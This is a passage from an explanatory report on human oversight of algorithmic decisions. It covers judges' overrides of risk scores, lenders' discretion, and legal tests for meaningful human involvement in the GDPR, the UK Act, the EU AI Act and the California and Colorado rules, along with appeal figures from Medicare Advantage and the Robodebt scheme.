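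Reviewers also learn little from experience when feedback is one-sided. A judge may hear that someone she released committed a violent crime, but she will never hear that someone she detained would have caused no trouble. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people in other cases, and misconduct did not measurably fall.

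Public scrutiny can have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little. An agency that measured only agreement with the algorithm would have counted the pre-election rise as an improvement.

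Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The judges already received a prediction of each defendant's risk, and that prediction did not change. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. She suggests that judges felt safer being lenient when they could share the blame for a bad result.

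Better feedback would cover many cases and include the errors that normally stay hidden. The bail study suggests that results for individual judges could be useful. Judges who did one percentage point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases did about 0.7 points worse, on average, in the second half. Luck alone would not explain this consistency. But most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify reliably who was good at overriding, even with hundreds of cases per judge.

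### Overrides with a different goal

So far an override has counted as harmful if it led to a worse result on the outcome the system predicts. This measure is fairly reasonable for the bail judges, because the law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct. Some judges might have cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates, but when Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

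Sentencing is different because judges may pursue several goals at once. In the early 2000s Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent crimes, hoping to keep more low-risk offenders out of prison and jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score, but detected no resulting improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

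One reason was that judges were often lenient with young defendants despite the high scores they tend to get. Age is among the strongest predictors of reoffending, but there is also a long tradition of treating the young as less to blame. In the working-paper version, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) estimate that the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

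Many of these overrides were mistakes if only the risk of reoffending matters, but someone who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance would see them as the main benefit of having a judge. The 2024 article estimates that following the score strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for young people, so deciding which policy is better requires more than the data.

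The same discretion also allowed less defensible differences. In a working paper, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities across Virginia, but disparities grew in the courts that responded to it most. This was partly because judges were more often lenient with white defendants with high scores than with Black defendants with the same scores. This could be selective adherence, but sentencing records cannot show what the judges believed.

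Racial gaps can also come from differences between courts. An earlier draft of the Kentucky study by Albright (2024) found that Black defendants benefited less from the recommendations than white defendants with identical scores. This was mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations. The abstract of her 2025 version no longer reports this finding, so it deserves some caution. But it shows how a racial gap could grow even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike.

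Comparing people with the same score has a weakness too, because they may present different risks. Prior convictions raise a person's score, but they partly reflect where police make arrests. Angelova and colleagues instead estimated how differently judges treated white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. By that standard, about a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm, and the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer.

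If reviewers entirely reject a tool's purpose, it may have no effect. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports interviews with 23 judges and other criminal justice officials in Pennsylvania, which had introduced a risk score to help judges find candidates for alternative sentences. Judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and some called it "useless" or "a waste of time".

An agency therefore has to decide which reasons for an override are legitimate before it counts how many overrides are wrong. For example, if a court system wants judges to be lenient with young people, it could build that leniency into the recommendations. The remaining overrides would be better evidence of whether judges have information that the score leaves out.

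## Whether the reviewer has real power, and how laws test for it

A reviewer can know that an output is wrong, have a legitimate reason to change it and still approve it. The Polish clerks who feared their supervisors' reaction, for example, were formally free to change a jobseeker's profile. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sterz and others on what an effective overseer needs: an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgment, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. A rule that lets reviewers override outputs gives them at most the power to intervene.

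### What it costs to disagree

Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval to override an automated output, but not to approve it. If an approval takes five minutes and a documented override takes 25, one override takes as long as five approvals, so a caseworker with a daily target falls behind whenever she disagrees with the output. Similarly, Cigna's doctors would have looked slow on their monthly scorecards if they had opened patients' files.

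A caseworker can also face more blame for overriding the system than for following it. If she pays a claim that the system marked as fraudulent and it turns out to be fraudulent, there is a record that she ignored a warning. If she refuses an honest claimant on the system's advice, she can cite that advice to defend her decision.

A simple calculation shows how this affects her decisions. Let p be her estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, A the blame she expects for approving a wrong output, B the blame for overriding a right one, and c the cost to her of the extra paperwork. Overriding is better for her personally only when

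p·A > (1 − p)·B + c

which means that p must be greater than (B + c)/(A + B). If both mistakes bring equal blame and there is no paperwork, she overrides whenever she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings four times as much blame, she needs to be more than 80% sure. If the paperwork is also half as unpleasant as the blame for a wrong approval, she needs to be more than 90% sure. She would then approve a refusal that she believes has an 85% chance of being wrong.

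Making overrides harder can sometimes be justified. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied would have done better by following the algorithm more often, and having to give written reasons might have stopped some of their worse overrides. Green lists written justification and supervisor approval among the mechanisms researchers still need to evaluate. An agency could also require written reasons for a random sample of agreements. That would take staff time, but it would give reviewers less reason to agree just to avoid the form.

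### Discretion in German banks

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, studied how such pressures work in German consumer lending. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. In the process they describe, a rule-based system combines the bank's own data with an outside credit score and shows the front-desk adviser a traffic light. Green means the adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means the adviser should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so the adviser passes the application to a risk analyst, who can consider further criteria and decide largely independently.

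Staff can also depart from the recommendation or avoid the system altogether. One adviser described a couple in which the husband had taken a severance payment shortly before retirement. The payment would easily cover the ten months until his pension started, but the system treated him as having no income. In another case, an employee processed a home loan manually for parents on parental leave. Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and add it to the roles that Crootof and colleagues listed.

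Züger and colleagues point out that whether employees use this freedom depends partly on what earns them a bonus or promotion. An employee whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts may be more cautious than one whose bonus depends on the total amount lent. The second employee has a reason to question red lights but little reason to question green ones, so employees could override the system often and still approve most of the loans the bank should have refused.

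They also describe a bank's "error culture", meaning what it counts as an error and what happens to the person who makes one. Employees who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the system's recommendation. If managers don't welcome criticism of the system, employees may keep correcting the same fault in individual applications without telling anyone who could fix it.

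Some staff did not know what kind of system they were overruling. Front-desk employees called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. An adviser who thinks the system has learned from thousands of similar borrowers may hesitate to overrule it, even if the light is red because a form has no field for severance pay.

The interviews show that bank staff have real discretion and value it, but not that they use it well. Züger and colleagues did not compare repayments on loans approved by overrides with those on other loans. They also heard about refusals that had little to do with the applicant. One adviser complained that colleagues turned customers down because someone else in the same line of business had once defaulted. Another expert described a bank that would refuse a loan over an employee's bad gut feeling, even when everything else looked good.

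### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist M.C. Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas this person protects the system. Chiodo and colleagues warn that a faulty system can stay in use because everyone blames the operator for its failure.

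Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongfully arrested solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect. Representatives of the three companies behind the technology blamed the officers for not investigating properly. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet Green reports that the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers because they had chosen to use the system.

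The officers, however, could have looked for other evidence before making an arrest, and with a system that unreliable they had every reason to. They had far more control than the motor vehicle clerk in Crootof and colleagues' example. But disciplining them did not make the next match more accurate. The department needed to deal with both the investigation and the decision to use the technology.

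Green describes how Austria's public employment service promoted its algorithm for sorting jobseekers as objective and precise, then answered criticism by calling it only a "second opinion" that staff had to review. The service can therefore credit the algorithm for good results and blame staff for failing to catch its mistakes.

How much responsibility a reviewer can fairly bear depends on what their answer can change. Chiodo and colleagues describe this mathematically by treating the reviewer as an "oracle", an outside source that a program consults during a calculation. A consultation is a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, and being able to stop the program does not count.

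They use this to separate three arrangements, illustrated here with hiring. Trivial monitoring involves no real queries, as when a recruiter can only accept a shortlist or halt the process. Endpoint action involves one real query at the end, as when the software presents ten candidates and the recruiter chooses one. In involved interaction, the person and the software go back and forth, as when the recruiter sets the criteria, questions a result and asks for a new search before choosing anyone.

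Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, because the person can bring in their values and see more of how the result came about. But it also makes blame harder to assign. If a recruiter answered 20 questions and the result is discriminatory, it may be impossible to tell which of her answers, if any, caused it. The argument is theoretical and assumes nothing about how good the recruiter's answers are. With more chances to intervene, the weaker bail judges could also have done more harm.

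### Green's false-security argument

To find out what governments expect of reviewers, Green collected 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. The documents take three approaches.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A token reviewer is enough to avoid the restriction |
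| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions | People often override algorithms for the worse |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients do little to improve decisions |

Green did not draw a random sample, so the numbers do not show how common each approach is worldwide. Ten of the 14 documents that stress discretion concern criminal justice and child welfare tools that he included because they were controversial. The survey also predates the newest American rules.

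Green draws on this survey and the research on how people use algorithms to argue that oversight rules fail to catch errors and also give officials and the public a false sense of security. Governments therefore adopt systems that they would otherwise have to improve or reject. For example, the department that runs the Allegheny screening tool said the tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion.

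Green finds the same reasoning in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so a score that only supports decisions the judge would have made anyway is useless. If the court did not trust the score to change sentences, he argues, it should not have let judges see it. The simulated sentencing experiments also suggest that judges may be unable to tell whether a score affected them.

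The bank interviews partly answer Green's objection that if an algorithm leaves out something essential, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. A bank could add a field for severance pay, but the next unusual applicant might have an inheritance tied up in court or a job that starts in a month. Nobody can list every such circumstance in advance, so some applicants will always need a person who can go outside the form. Green's objection still applies to the employee with the bad gut feeling, who can also go outside the form.

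Evidence since Green's article, notably the Colorado child-protection trial, is also somewhat more favourable. But that trial could not establish that workers with a score did better than the score alone, and a policy that relies on workers to correct the tool needs evidence that they do. Crootof and colleagues' list of roles suggests another reply, that a reviewer may be there to give reasons or take responsibility as well as to reduce errors. That would justify having a reviewer, but not telling the public that the reviewer makes an inaccurate system safe.

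The false-security argument also depends on what governments would do without oversight rules. Green shows that officials cite human review when they defend their systems, but not that they would have abandoned or improved those systems without that defense. If a government would have used the same system anyway, dropping the reviewer would remove a weak safeguard and gain nothing. Green wants governments to show that human review works and to get public approval before they use an algorithm, rather than simply drop the review.

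### What counts as human involvement

Lawmakers and courts have tried to close the loophole for token reviewers in several ways. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with exceptions, "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Read literally, the article would not apply if an employee clicked "approve" 3,000 times an hour. European regulators rejected that reading. Their guidance, which Green quotes, requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

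The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA had calculated a credit score, but a bank had refused the loan, so SCHUFA argued that it had not decided anything. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Züger and colleagues read the judgment more broadly, as covering any process in which a person merely accepts a system's recommendation. On either reading, the test is how far the result depends on the score. The court did not say how much dependence is too much, and a high rate of agreement with the score would not settle whether a lender had crossed that line.

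In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said that its employees had made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown that the employees' part was more than symbolic, or what qualifications and knowledge they had. It mattered a great deal that Uber had to provide this evidence, because the drivers could not have known what happened inside the company. In the Ola case, the court also treated certain profiling of drivers, including scores for the probability of fraud, as automated decision-making.

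In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 wrote meaningful human involvement into legislation. Under the rules in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act leaves much of the definition of "meaningful" to guidance. In 2020 the UK regulator had already warned, in a passage Green quotes, that a decision does not escape the rules on solely automated decisions just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it.

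California's new privacy regulations, which take effect on 1 January 2027, are more specific. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out what a person must do for their involvement to count:

- know how to interpret and use the output
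- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

A business that meets this test falls outside the regulations, so it has a strong reason to say that its reviewers meet it.

Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, having a competent reviewer does not exempt anyone. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, including many hiring tools, so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the 2024 text, these requirements were to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until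 as late as December 2027. Chiodo and colleagues criticise both Article 14 and the GDPR for not distinguishing trivial monitoring from involved interaction.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies when an output "materially influences" an important decision about a person. Zweifel-Keegan explains that this means the output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome. The state's attorney general adopted rules for judging material influence in November 2026. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules extend to decisions about existing loans and debts.

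The recruiting consultant Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. If software produces a score, rank or recommendation about a job applicant, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it influenced the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided, such as evidence that they independently reviewed substantial other information and had the authority, expertise and "time reasonably necessary" to do so.

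While the rules were still a draft, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that a low threshold would cover almost any output that a person looked at before reaching the same result, even if they reached it independently. A recruiter can do this if she sees that a candidate ranks first, then reads the application and finds that the candidate is plainly the best. But an applicant cannot show what the recruiter was thinking, and the recruiter may not know how much the ranking swayed her. The employer can at least keep records of what the recruiter read and how long she took.

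Employers can also use a decision that did not match the output as evidence. This seems to have changed since the August draft. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the presumption in the draft applied only if the output was consistent with the final outcome. A mismatch is weak evidence of careful review for the same reason an override rate is. An employer could tell recruiters to reject the top candidate now and then, which would put mismatches on record but make some decisions worse. A mismatch also doesn't prove independence, since a recruiter who picks the second name on a list may still have ignored everyone below the tenth.

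The draft in the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) had a more useful list of factors for deciding whether an output was only a minimal influence. They included whether the person saw the output before deciding and whether they saw the primary evidence or only the output. An employer can control both, for instance by having recruiters read applications and record a first choice before they see any scores.

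For now, these rules put little pressure on employers. Staney notes that they are adopted but not yet final, that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that employers get 60 days to fix a violation. A court has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

### One recruiter and a ranked list

Suppose 200 people apply for a job. Software scores and ranks the applications, and a recruiter chooses five people to interview. In the first version, she invites the top five without opening any applications. In the second, she knows what the score measures, spends three hours reading the top 20 applications, and invites four of the top five and the person ranked 14th. She doesn't need her manager's permission to depart from the ranking.

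The table shows how each set of rules would probably apply if the company were within its reach.

| Rules | She invites the top five unread | She reads the top 20 and chooses |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Solely automated in substance | Probably outside the article for the 20, unless her choice still draws strongly on the scores |
| UK rules | No meaningful human involvement | Probably meaningful for the 20 |
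| EU AI Act, once it applies to hiring tools | Oversight duties apply, and the employer has probably failed to organise proper oversight | The same duties apply, and her training and authority help the employer meet them |
| California | Covered, because her involvement does not count | Probably not covered for the 20 |
| Colorado | Presumed to have influenced the decision, with no good rebuttal | Presumed to have influenced the decision, but the employer can probably rebut this with records |

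Colorado's rules include a similar example. A hiring manager reads work samples and interviews candidates, but also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, though the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the first name on the list.

The table leaves out the 180 applicants whose files the recruiter never opens in either version. The software in effect rejected them by ranking them too low to be read. If each rejection counts as a separate decision, no person took a meaningful part in theirs, however carefully the recruiter read the other 20 applications. Colorado's August draft addressed this directly. According to Fisher Phillips, its presumption also covers outputs that screen what the decision-maker sees. Under the other rules, the employer would struggle to show that anyone had considered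 the person in 150th place.

Even when California's rules apply, that person may have no right to a human decision. Businesses normally have to let people opt out of the technology or appeal to a human reviewer. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools that employers use only to assess whether applicants can do the job, provided the tools work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. A ranking tool could qualify, though the company might still have to explain the technology to her.

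A reviewer can pass any of these tests and still make bad decisions. The bail judges would pass California's test if they understood the score, although most of them did worse than the algorithm. A recruiter who follows an excellent ranking without reading anything would fail the test but might still invite better candidates. The tests can show that someone could have corrected an error, but the employer would have to check results to learn whether they did.

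Employers in Colorado can also avoid the question by changing the tool. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes software that only summarises, organises or presents information for human review, as long as it produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision. A company could therefore replace the ranked list with a summary of each application, in alphabetical order. The recruiter would have no ranking to defer to, but she would have to read 200 summaries. If a summary left out a candidate's best qualification, she would find it only by opening the full application.

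## Review requested by the person affected

Some of the 180 applicants whose files the recruiter never opened might still get a human decision if they could ask for one. In routine review, the agency or its software chooses which cases a person checks, and the reviewer often has only the information the software had. When review happens on request, the affected person chooses the case and may know something missing from the file, such as that she has already paid the debt or that the criminal record belongs to someone with the same name.

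Both differences help the reviewer. New facts increase the share of errors that the reviewer could detect. People who object are also more likely to have received a wrong decision, so errors should be more common in the cases they bring. The reviewer in the earlier example detects 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 10% of correct decisions. If half of 100 requested cases are wrong, this reviewer corrects 30 and introduces five new errors, so errors fall from 50 to 25.

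### From notice to result

A wrongly refused person has to get through several steps before a review helps her. The table starts with 1,000 such people and uses an assumed pass rate of 80% at each step.

| Step | How a person can drop out | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The letter goes to an old address, or omits the right to a review | 800 |
| Reasons | The letter cites "internal policy", so she can't tell what went wrong | 640 |
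| Access to data | She never sees the record that contains the mistake | 512 |
| Request | She is ill, misses the deadline or expects to lose | 410 |
| Fresh look | The reviewer repeats the first decision without considering her evidence | 328 |
| Result | The correction comes after she has moved out or someone else has the job | 262 |

Only about a quarter of these people get a correction in time to help them, although no single step looks especially bad. Sending everyone a perfect notice would raise the number only from 262 to 328. In practice, some steps lose more people than others, and the request step can lose by far the most.

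### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, the American public health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. The insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Published figures on these decisions cover all denials, whether or not software was involved.

In 2024 the insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%), according to *KFF*, a Fierce Healthcare news report on research by the health policy organisation KFF. Patients or their representatives appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials (KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*). That makes about 470,000 appeals, 380,000 full or partial reversals,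 and 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

Appeals are also rare in traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorisation far less often than private insurers do. KFF found that patients in traditional Medicare appealed only 6.4% of denials in 2022.

This does not mean that about 80% of all denials were wrong, because patients with strong evidence or a helpful doctor are probably more likely to appeal. The next table shows three situations that would produce the published figures. In each, insurers deny 10,000 requests, receive 1,150 appeals and reverse 928 denials. For simplicity, the insurers decide every appeal correctly.

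| Wrong denials | Share of wrongly denied patients who appeal | Share of rightly denied patients who appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 2.5% |
| 3,000 | 31% | 3.2% |
| 8,070 | 11.5% | 11.5% |

The reversal rate equals the error rate only in the last row, where wrongly and rightly denied patients are equally likely to appeal. The real error rate could be higher than 80% if patients with the best cases were often too ill to appeal. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the 2024 figures show only that at least 9% of denials were wrong.

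A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was careless, either. The insurer may have lacked a medical record that the doctor sent with the appeal. The reason for the reversal matters little to the patient, who needed the treatment in both cases, but the insurer has to know it to decide whether to fix a rule or ask for the right documents at the start.

More recent figures come from the insurers. A 2024 federal rule requires them to post their approval and denial rates every year, as KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* explains. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit services for older people, says the first round, for 2025, covers 14 companies and about 71 million people across several programmes. Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* gives KFF's results.

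| Type of insurance | Requests denied, 2025 | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care (for people with low incomes) | 14% | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplaces | 18% | 43% |

Appeals were again rare. The increase in Medicare Advantage denials from 7.7% to 12% may be partly due to the change of source, because the 2025 figures cover only the largest insurers. MedCity News (2026) reports that denial rates ranged from 5% at Elevance to 17% at UnitedHealth Group.

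Making appeals easier can itself lower the reversal rate, so the lower rates in the other two programmes don't show that their denials were more accurate. Suppose that in the middle row of the earlier table, half of the wrongly denied patients and a fifth of the rightly denied ones appealed. The insurers would then reverse only 52% of the appealed denials, but 572 more patients would get treatment they had wrongly been refused.

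### The right to human review in Colorado

Colorado's law on automated decisions gives people a right to request human review when a system's output has materially influenced an "adverse outcome", such as a refusal, a termination or materially worse terms. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, illustrate the process with a low-income tenant. Her landlord's software predicts that she is unlikely to pay her rent, so the landlord decides not to renew her lease.

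Within 30 days of the decision, the landlord must tell her what part the software played and give the principal reasons. Under the August draft, citing internal policies is not enough. If the reason was a risk score, the landlord must include the score in the notice and identify the data behind it. If information was missing, the landlord must specify in the notice what information would be needed.

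The tenant can then ask for the data. In the example, she finds that her history lists breaches of the rental agreement but omits the investigations that cleared her. She can have factual errors corrected, but Zweifel-Keegan notes that she cannot do the same for opinions, predictions or scores. Under the August draft, if the landlord got a fact from somebody else and has no documents to support it, her word is enough to establish that it is wrong. If she asks for reconsideration, the landlord has to make the decision again with the corrected data.

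Repeating the decision would not help this tenant, because the software cannot take the investigations into account. She therefore requests a human review, explains what she contests and attaches evidence that the investigators cleared her. The reviewer has to consider that evidence directly.

The August draft set three standards for reviewers. They had to be independent, meaning that, where feasible, they had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. They needed knowledge of the subject that matched the seriousness of the decision, and training on the factors the software uses. They also needed the authority to change the result, without pressure from senior managers or fear of retaliation. The written answer had to address the evidence in the case rather than describe how the software generally works.

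The draft did not always require reviewers to look at the evidence. In another example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and the reviewer confirms only that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off. Such a review would catch a malfunction but not a badly chosen cut-off. The draft also treated a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful, although an override is weak evidence that the reviewer worked carefully.

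A company has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The draft's factors for judging this included the harm, whether it could be undone, the cost of the review and the company's size. Under the draft, the company had to prove that a review would be unreasonable. The draft presumed that review was reasonable for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing.

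Staney reports that the rules adopted in November keep two important parts of the August draft. A company must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and automated decision-making technology "may not assist" in the review. The adopted rules extend the time companies have to answer requests for further information to 15 days. The August draft required them to provide information about the system immediately online, or within 10 business days for requests by post or email.

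The ban on automated help protects the person from a reviewer who defers to a second system. It does not remove the original system's influence, because the reviewer usually knows what that system concluded. The ban could also rule out useful tools, such as the Los Angeles court assistant, which makes a recommendation on each legal requirement. A tool that only found the relevant pages might still be allowed, since the law excludes some software that only organises information.

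### What business and consumer groups want

Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, sets out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to a revised draft from October. He argues that the review rule goes further than the law, which he says requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. His reading of the law is doubtful because, according to the Colorado Department of Law, the law's definition of human review also requires the reviewer to consider relevant, available primary evidence. The Chamber has a better case on details such as the reviewer's place in the company hierarchy, which the department added to explain what meaningful authority requires.

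Crenshaw also opposes giving people their scores, because competitors or fraudsters could use them to work out how a model operates. One tenant's score reveals little, but a fraud ring could compare the scores of many fake applicants. He would instead have companies disclose the categories of data behind a score. That would protect the model, but applicants who don't know their scores can't tell how far below the cut-off they fell.

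The October draft required companies to name their data sources, including data brokers, courts and former employers. The Chamber wants companies to be allowed to name only categories, such as "public records", because a company with many suppliers may be unable to trace every source. A tenant with a false eviction record would then know what kind of source was wrong, but not whom to ask for a correction. The Chamber also asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date the duties apply, and for a published cost estimate.

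The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay want stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the public hearing in October. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, is more specific. Thornhill wants people to receive reasons for their own decision that they can investigate and challenge. She also wants companies to record what the reviewer considered. The August draft required only a record of the evidence available to the reviewer, which is weaker because a reviewer may not open every available document.

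### Who does the work

Even a well-designed right to review leaves much of the work to the person the decision harmed. The tenant has to read the notice, request her data, find the mistake and collect evidence, possibly while looking for somewhere to live. If the landlord takes all the time allowed, she could learn of the decision on day 30 and get the review's result on day 75. Under the August draft, requesting and correcting her data first could add another 45 days.

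One option is to pause the decision until the review is over, which the August draft required "where possible". The tenant could then stay in her home. But some people with weak cases will ask for review to gain time, and a landlord may lose rent. A pause also helps mainly when a decision takes away something the person already has. A rejected job applicant gains nothing from it unless the employer keeps the job open, and a benefit claimant who is refused an advance still needs the money during the review.

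Another response is to review severe cases automatically. Colorado's presumption for basic needs makes it harder for a company to refuse a request for review, but someone still has to make the request. Care after a hospital stay would be a good candidate for automatic review. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) describes government reports that found much higher denial rates for some of this care than for prior authorisation overall. A patient just out of hospital is also in a poor position to prepare an appeal.

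The workload need not be prohibitive. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 3.6 million Medicare Advantage denials that nobody appealed in 2024 would have taken about 900,000 hours, a year's work for roughly 540 full-time reviewers across all the insurers. Reviewing only severe cases would take fewer reviewers. But automatic review loses the main advantage of review on request if the reviewer sees only the original file. The reviewer would need to call the patient or her doctor and ask what the file is missing.

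A representative can do some of the work of seeking a review, while the affected person still decides whether to seek one. In Medicare Advantage, a health professional has usually ordered the treatment and already has the records an appeal needs. A tenant or jobseeker may have no such ally and would need a lawyer, a union or an advice charity. An adviser who sees many clients can also notice a recurring mistake that each client would think was isolated. However, someone has to fund free representation, and it helps only people who know they have something to challenge.

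### Using one appeal to correct many decisions

A successful appeal often reveals a fault that affects other people. Cigna eventually paid for van Terheyden's vitamin D test, but its requirement of an earlier documented deficiency could have led it to refuse anyone else in his position. Robodebt's income averaging likewise affected many people.

Suppose a landlord's software counts alleged breaches against tenants even after investigators have cleared them, and 400 tenants wrongly lose their leases as a result. If 12 of them win a review and the landlord corrects only their cases, 388 wrong decisions remain. The landlord could instead record why each reviewer reversed the decision, search for other tenants with the same kind of entry, and reopen their cases without waiting for requests. It would also have to change the software to prevent the mistake from recurring.

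The August draft supported part of this. It required companies to keep each reviewer's written justification, and it allowed a reviewer who found a malfunction to have the system corrected and the decision repeated. But its review rule did not require the company to look for other people affected by the same fault. A company has little reason to look unless a regulator requires it to, because it has to pay for every further correction.

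Published figures could help outsiders find such faults, but only if they are detailed enough. The new American figures combine all medical services, and Becker's reports that KFF therefore could not analyse which ones insurers had refused. If an insurer reversed 95% of appealed denials for one kind of scan and 40% for everything else, its criterion for that scan would probably be bad, but its overall reversal rate would not show this.

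Appeals are a poor way to find faults that a person cannot see in her own case. An applicant ranked 150th may not know that the system marks down everyone who took time off to care for a relative. People whom the system wrongly favours have no reason to appeal. If an agency corrects only the faults that appeals reveal, its system will improve fastest for people who have the time and help to appeal.

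## What affected people know that designers and reviewers do not

A successful appeal can reveal a fault that designers missed, but only after the system has harmed somebody. People who live with such decisions may know things that designers and reviewers don't, and could sometimes have pointed out the fault before the system went into use.

| What people may know | Example |
|---|---|
| What a record leaves out | A tax record gives a year's earnings but not the months in which the person earned them |
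| How a rule works in daily life | A rule requires payslips from an employer that closed three years ago |
| Which errors do most damage | A payment that arrives two weeks late is a nuisance to one claimant and costs another her home |
| How people react to being scored | Parents stop asking for help because they fear that each request will raise their risk score |
| Whether the goal is right | A housing score favours people who cost hospitals and jails the most, but applicants think it should favour those in most danger |

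An agency that learns what its records omit can give reviewers the information they need to detect more errors. Knowing which errors do the most damage helps it decide how much more weight to give a wrongful refusal than a wrongful payment. Whether a system has the right goal is partly a question of values, so people who understand the system's effects very well can still disagree about that goal.

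### How Robodebt invented income

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes how it worked. The system took a person's annual pay from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year. It then compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had not under-reported. If they could not, the agency demanded money back.

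Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims benefits only while she is out of work and correctly reports no earnings.

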